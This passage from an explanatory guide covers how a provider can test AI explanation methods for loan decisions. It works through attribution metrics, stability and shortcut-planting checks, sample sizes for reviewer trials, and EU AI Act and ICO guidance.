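Huang and Chan found this problem in a newer version of the two measures, which blanks out words at random instead of deleting the highlighted ones. Each word stays with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a word with a score of 0.9 stays nine times out of ten. The measures then compare three distances from the model's original next-token probabilities:

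soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D₁) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D₂ / D₀

D₀ is the distance when every word is blank, D₁ is the distance when high-scoring words tend to stay, and D₂ is the distance when they tend to disappear. Higher scores are better for both soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness. If D₀ is 0.8, D₁ is 0.2 and D₂ is 0.4, soft sufficiency is 0.75 and soft comprehensiveness is 0.50.

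A method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more words, whether or not they are the right ones. On film reviews, random scores reached a soft sufficiency of 0.132, ahead of integrated gradients at 0.089. The random scores kept about 80 words per review, and integrated gradients kept about 18. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, came first with 0.138, but it kept 62 words per review.

Their correction raises every score s to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average equals a target π:

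(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. Suppose method A gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and method B gives them 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04. A keeps 2 words on average and B only 1.26, although both rank the words the same way. With a target of π = 0.5, A's scores stay as they are and B's need α = 0.5, which takes their square roots. The two methods then have identical scores and get the same result.

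Huang and Chan repeated the measurement for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and used the area under the resulting curve. They tested two language models on five data sets. The methods included DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input; value zeroing, which blanks a token's value vectors; and ReAGent, which replaces words with suggestions from a second language model.

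| Method | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Plain gradients | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
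| Last-layer attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

With equal amounts of text, every method beat random scores on sufficiency, and no method was clearly the best. Grad-ELLM had the highest comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Llama comes from one data set of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.398. (The measure exceeds 1 when partly blanked text changes the output more than fully blank text does.) On the other four data sets, it averaged 0.55, slightly below attention and value zeroing at 0.57. Random scores also beat three methods on comprehensiveness on Llama and two on Mistral.

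Most methods did better than random scores only when more than half of the words were kept. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the wrong words highest. Either way, these results give little support to a display that highlights a tenth of the words. A provider should run the comparison on its own documents, include random scores, and check the result for the amount of text its display highlights.

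### Making harmless changes

LIME and Kernel SHAP use random samples, so the provider should first run them twice on the same input. If the three most important factors differ between runs, the method needs more samples.

Next, the provider can change details that shouldn't matter, for example by correcting a typing error in Alex's letter, rephrasing a polite sentence or reordering the bank statements. If the recommendation stays the same but the highlighted sentences often change, either the explanation method is unstable or the model reaches the same recommendation in a different way. Removing the newly highlighted sentences and rerunning the model can help tell these apart. In both cases, an officer who sees only one version would be wrong to treat its top sentence as the reason for the refusal.

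Some people may also try to mislead the reviewer. Sarpong and Commey cite studies in which deliberate manipulation produced arbitrary attribution maps while hardly changing the prediction. If applicants upload their own documents, the provider should therefore test both innocent edits and edits designed to move the highlighting.

Stability is no proof of faithfulness, so the provider should also check that replacing the model's weights with random numbers changes the maps.

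### Planting a shortcut

To test whether a display can expose shortcuts, the provider needs a model with a known shortcut. For the loan model, it could add a meaningless column to the training data that is 1 for most applicants who defaulted and 0 for most others. After training, it should switch the column's value in new applications to confirm that the model relies on the column. Staff who don't know about the column then look at explanations from this model and a normal one, and report anything suspicious.

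Retraining a large language model for this purpose is usually too expensive, but the provider can add an instruction to the prompt, such as "recommend refusal if the letter mentions a debt-advice charity". Once reruns confirm that the model follows the instruction, a good context attribution should point to both the instruction and the sentence about the charity. This test is easier to pass than one that requires finding a shortcut the model learned in training, because the instruction is in the prompt.

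False alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose staff find the shortcut in 16 of 20 models that have one and report a shortcut in 6 of 20 models that don't. If one in 20 of the provider's real models has such a shortcut, the probability that a reported shortcut exists is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 12%

A report would then be a reason to test the model further but not to withdraw it. If staff miss most of the planted shortcuts, the provider must not present a display that shows no shortcuts as evidence that the model has none.

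### Running a trial with reviewers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily cover effective human oversight. The provider has to observe people at work. It should randomly assign reviewers to see the output with or without the explanation, and give both groups the same files, time limits and training. The participants should be working reviewers, because students or the provider's engineers may read the explanation differently.

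The files must include outputs that the provider knows to be wrong. Real mistakes by the system are better than invented ones, and they should cover the failures that matter most, such as a misread bank statement, an outdated policy or a shortcut. The reviewers shouldn't know how many outputs are wrong. The provider then reports two figures for each group instead of overall accuracy, which can hide missed errors:

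- errors caught, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers questioned or overrode;
- correct outputs accepted, which is the share of right outputs that they let through.

Suppose officers catch 55% of wrong memos without the explanation, and the provider wants to be able to detect a rise to 70%. The number of wrong outputs that each group must judge is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

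n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.21) / 0.0225 ≈ 160

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so a display with no effect would appear to have one in 5% of trials. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. Smaller effects need far more data, and the same formula gives about 1,530 judgements per group for a rise from 55% to 60%.

The 160 judgements must be independent, but one careful officer may catch nearly every error and a hurried one very few. If each reviewer judges k wrong outputs, the provider should multiply n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how similar one reviewer's results are to each other. With ρ = 0.1, the trial needs:

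| Wrong outputs per reviewer | Judgements of wrong outputs per group | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 10 | 304 | 31 |
| 20 | 464 | 24 |

Increasing the number of wrong outputs from 10 to 20 reduces the number of reviewers needed per group by only seven. Spreading many different errors among the reviewers is also better, because if everyone judges the same ten, the trial mainly tests how the display works on those ten.

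The share of wrong outputs is a compromise between realism and workload. If half of the memos are wrong, each reviewer needs to judge only 20 to see 10 errors, but will probably be more alert than at work. If one in ten is wrong, each reviewer has to judge 100, so 62 reviewers make 6,200 judgements instead of 1,240.

Before the trial, the provider should decide how many false alarms it would accept for each extra error caught. Suppose that with the explanation, officers catch 70% of errors instead of 55%, but accept only 75% of correct memos instead of 85%. Among 1,000 memos with 50 errors, they would catch about 7 or 8 more errors and question 95 more correct memos, which is about 13 false alarms for each extra error caught. A lender might accept that ratio for refusals, where a mistake harms the applicant, but not for routine reminders.

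An explanation may still help reviewers even if a trial finds no statistically significant benefit. If reviewers catch 55% of errors without the explanation and 60% with it, with 160 independent judgements in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16. The provider can say that it has found no benefit, and should run a larger trial before claiming one. If reviewers clearly catch fewer errors with the explanation, the provider should remove it even if they like it.

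### What to tell deployers

The deployer's staff can't see most of the choices behind a chart. Sarpong and Commey argue that there is no "assumption-free" feature-attribution method, and propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. They group the choices under five headings: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the method compares the input with, which path it follows between the two, which altered inputs it uses, and what quantity it passes back through the network. Not all five apply to every method; SHAP, for example, has no path.

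A loan officer doesn't need all this detail, but the deployer does need enough to train officers and to notice when the chart no longer fits its customers. For Alex's bar chart, the provider's notice could look like this (the figures are illustrations):

| Item | What the notice says |
|---|---|
| Method | TreeSHAP, with missing factors filled in from the reference applicants |
| Target | The score from 0 to 100, not the probability that the customer will repay |
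| Reference input | 500 recently approved applicants with an average score of 66 |
| Known failures | Similar columns can swap places after retraining; staff missed 4 of 20 planted shortcuts |
| Trial result | Errors caught and correct outputs accepted, with and without the chart |
| What not to infer | That the score is right because the bars add up, that changing a factor will add the points in its bar, or that a fact without a bar doesn't matter |

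The target of a citation is a single statement. The notice should explain whether the software checks that the source supports that statement, and it should warn officers not to infer from the citation that the model used the source.

*Article 13* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the instructions for high-risk systems to state the accuracy that deployers can expect and the known circumstances that may affect it. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, and how deployers should interpret that output. They must also cover the human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation. The article doesn't set a test that an explanation must pass, and "where applicable" allows for systems that offer no explanation.

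In its *Task 3* guidance, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls supplementary tools such as SHAP and LIME imperfect approximations and warns that relying on them too heavily may mislead. The ICO suggests making fidelity, a close match to the system's behaviour, the main goal. Organisations should also explain the tools' limits to the people who use the explanations and to those affected by the decisions. The guidance's checklist asks for accounts of the model's logic that are "plausible, accurate, and easily understandable". A provider should test accuracy and plausibility separately.

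The ICO also recommends recording every model update and how it affects the outputs, and making clear who is responsible for validating the system's explainability. An update can make earlier test results obsolete, so the provider should repeat the tests after retraining the model or changing the reference sample, the search component or an external language model.

Formal duties alone may not produce useful explanations. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight legal, compliance and technical experts in Europe about the AI Act. Several feared that vague rules would lead companies to add superficial explanations just to comply. One said that tools like SHAP are "too technical for most end-users", and others said that many organisations lack the skills to use them correctly. The experts wanted clearer standards, rules for individual sectors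 and explanations designed around their users. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, and none of the eight worked as a reviewer, but their concerns are a good reason to test the notice as well as the chart. The provider could ask a few officers to read both and say what they would tell Alex. If they promise that lower credit use will add 17 points, the warning hasn't worked.

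### European standards and guidelines

The European standard for human oversight is still a draft. Germany's standards body published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft has clauses on testing for automation bias (overreliance), helping the people assigned to oversight interpret outputs, and training material for them. A trial that counts the errors reviewers miss should be useful preparation, although the final requirements may change.

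Human oversight was originally part of a broader draft. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still referred to a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight. Transparency now has its own draft, and so does logging (iTeh Standards, *AI trustworthiness framework*).

The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI covers quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the European Commission announced its publication in the EU's Official Journal on 19 October 2026. Providers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, but a quality-management standard doesn't establish whether a heatmap helps a doctor. On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission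 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* cover Article 50, which includes duties such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. They don't cover the instructions that Article 13 requires, and they aren't guidance on explanations. Until the oversight standard is final, providers can use the practical recommendations in AESIA's guideline.
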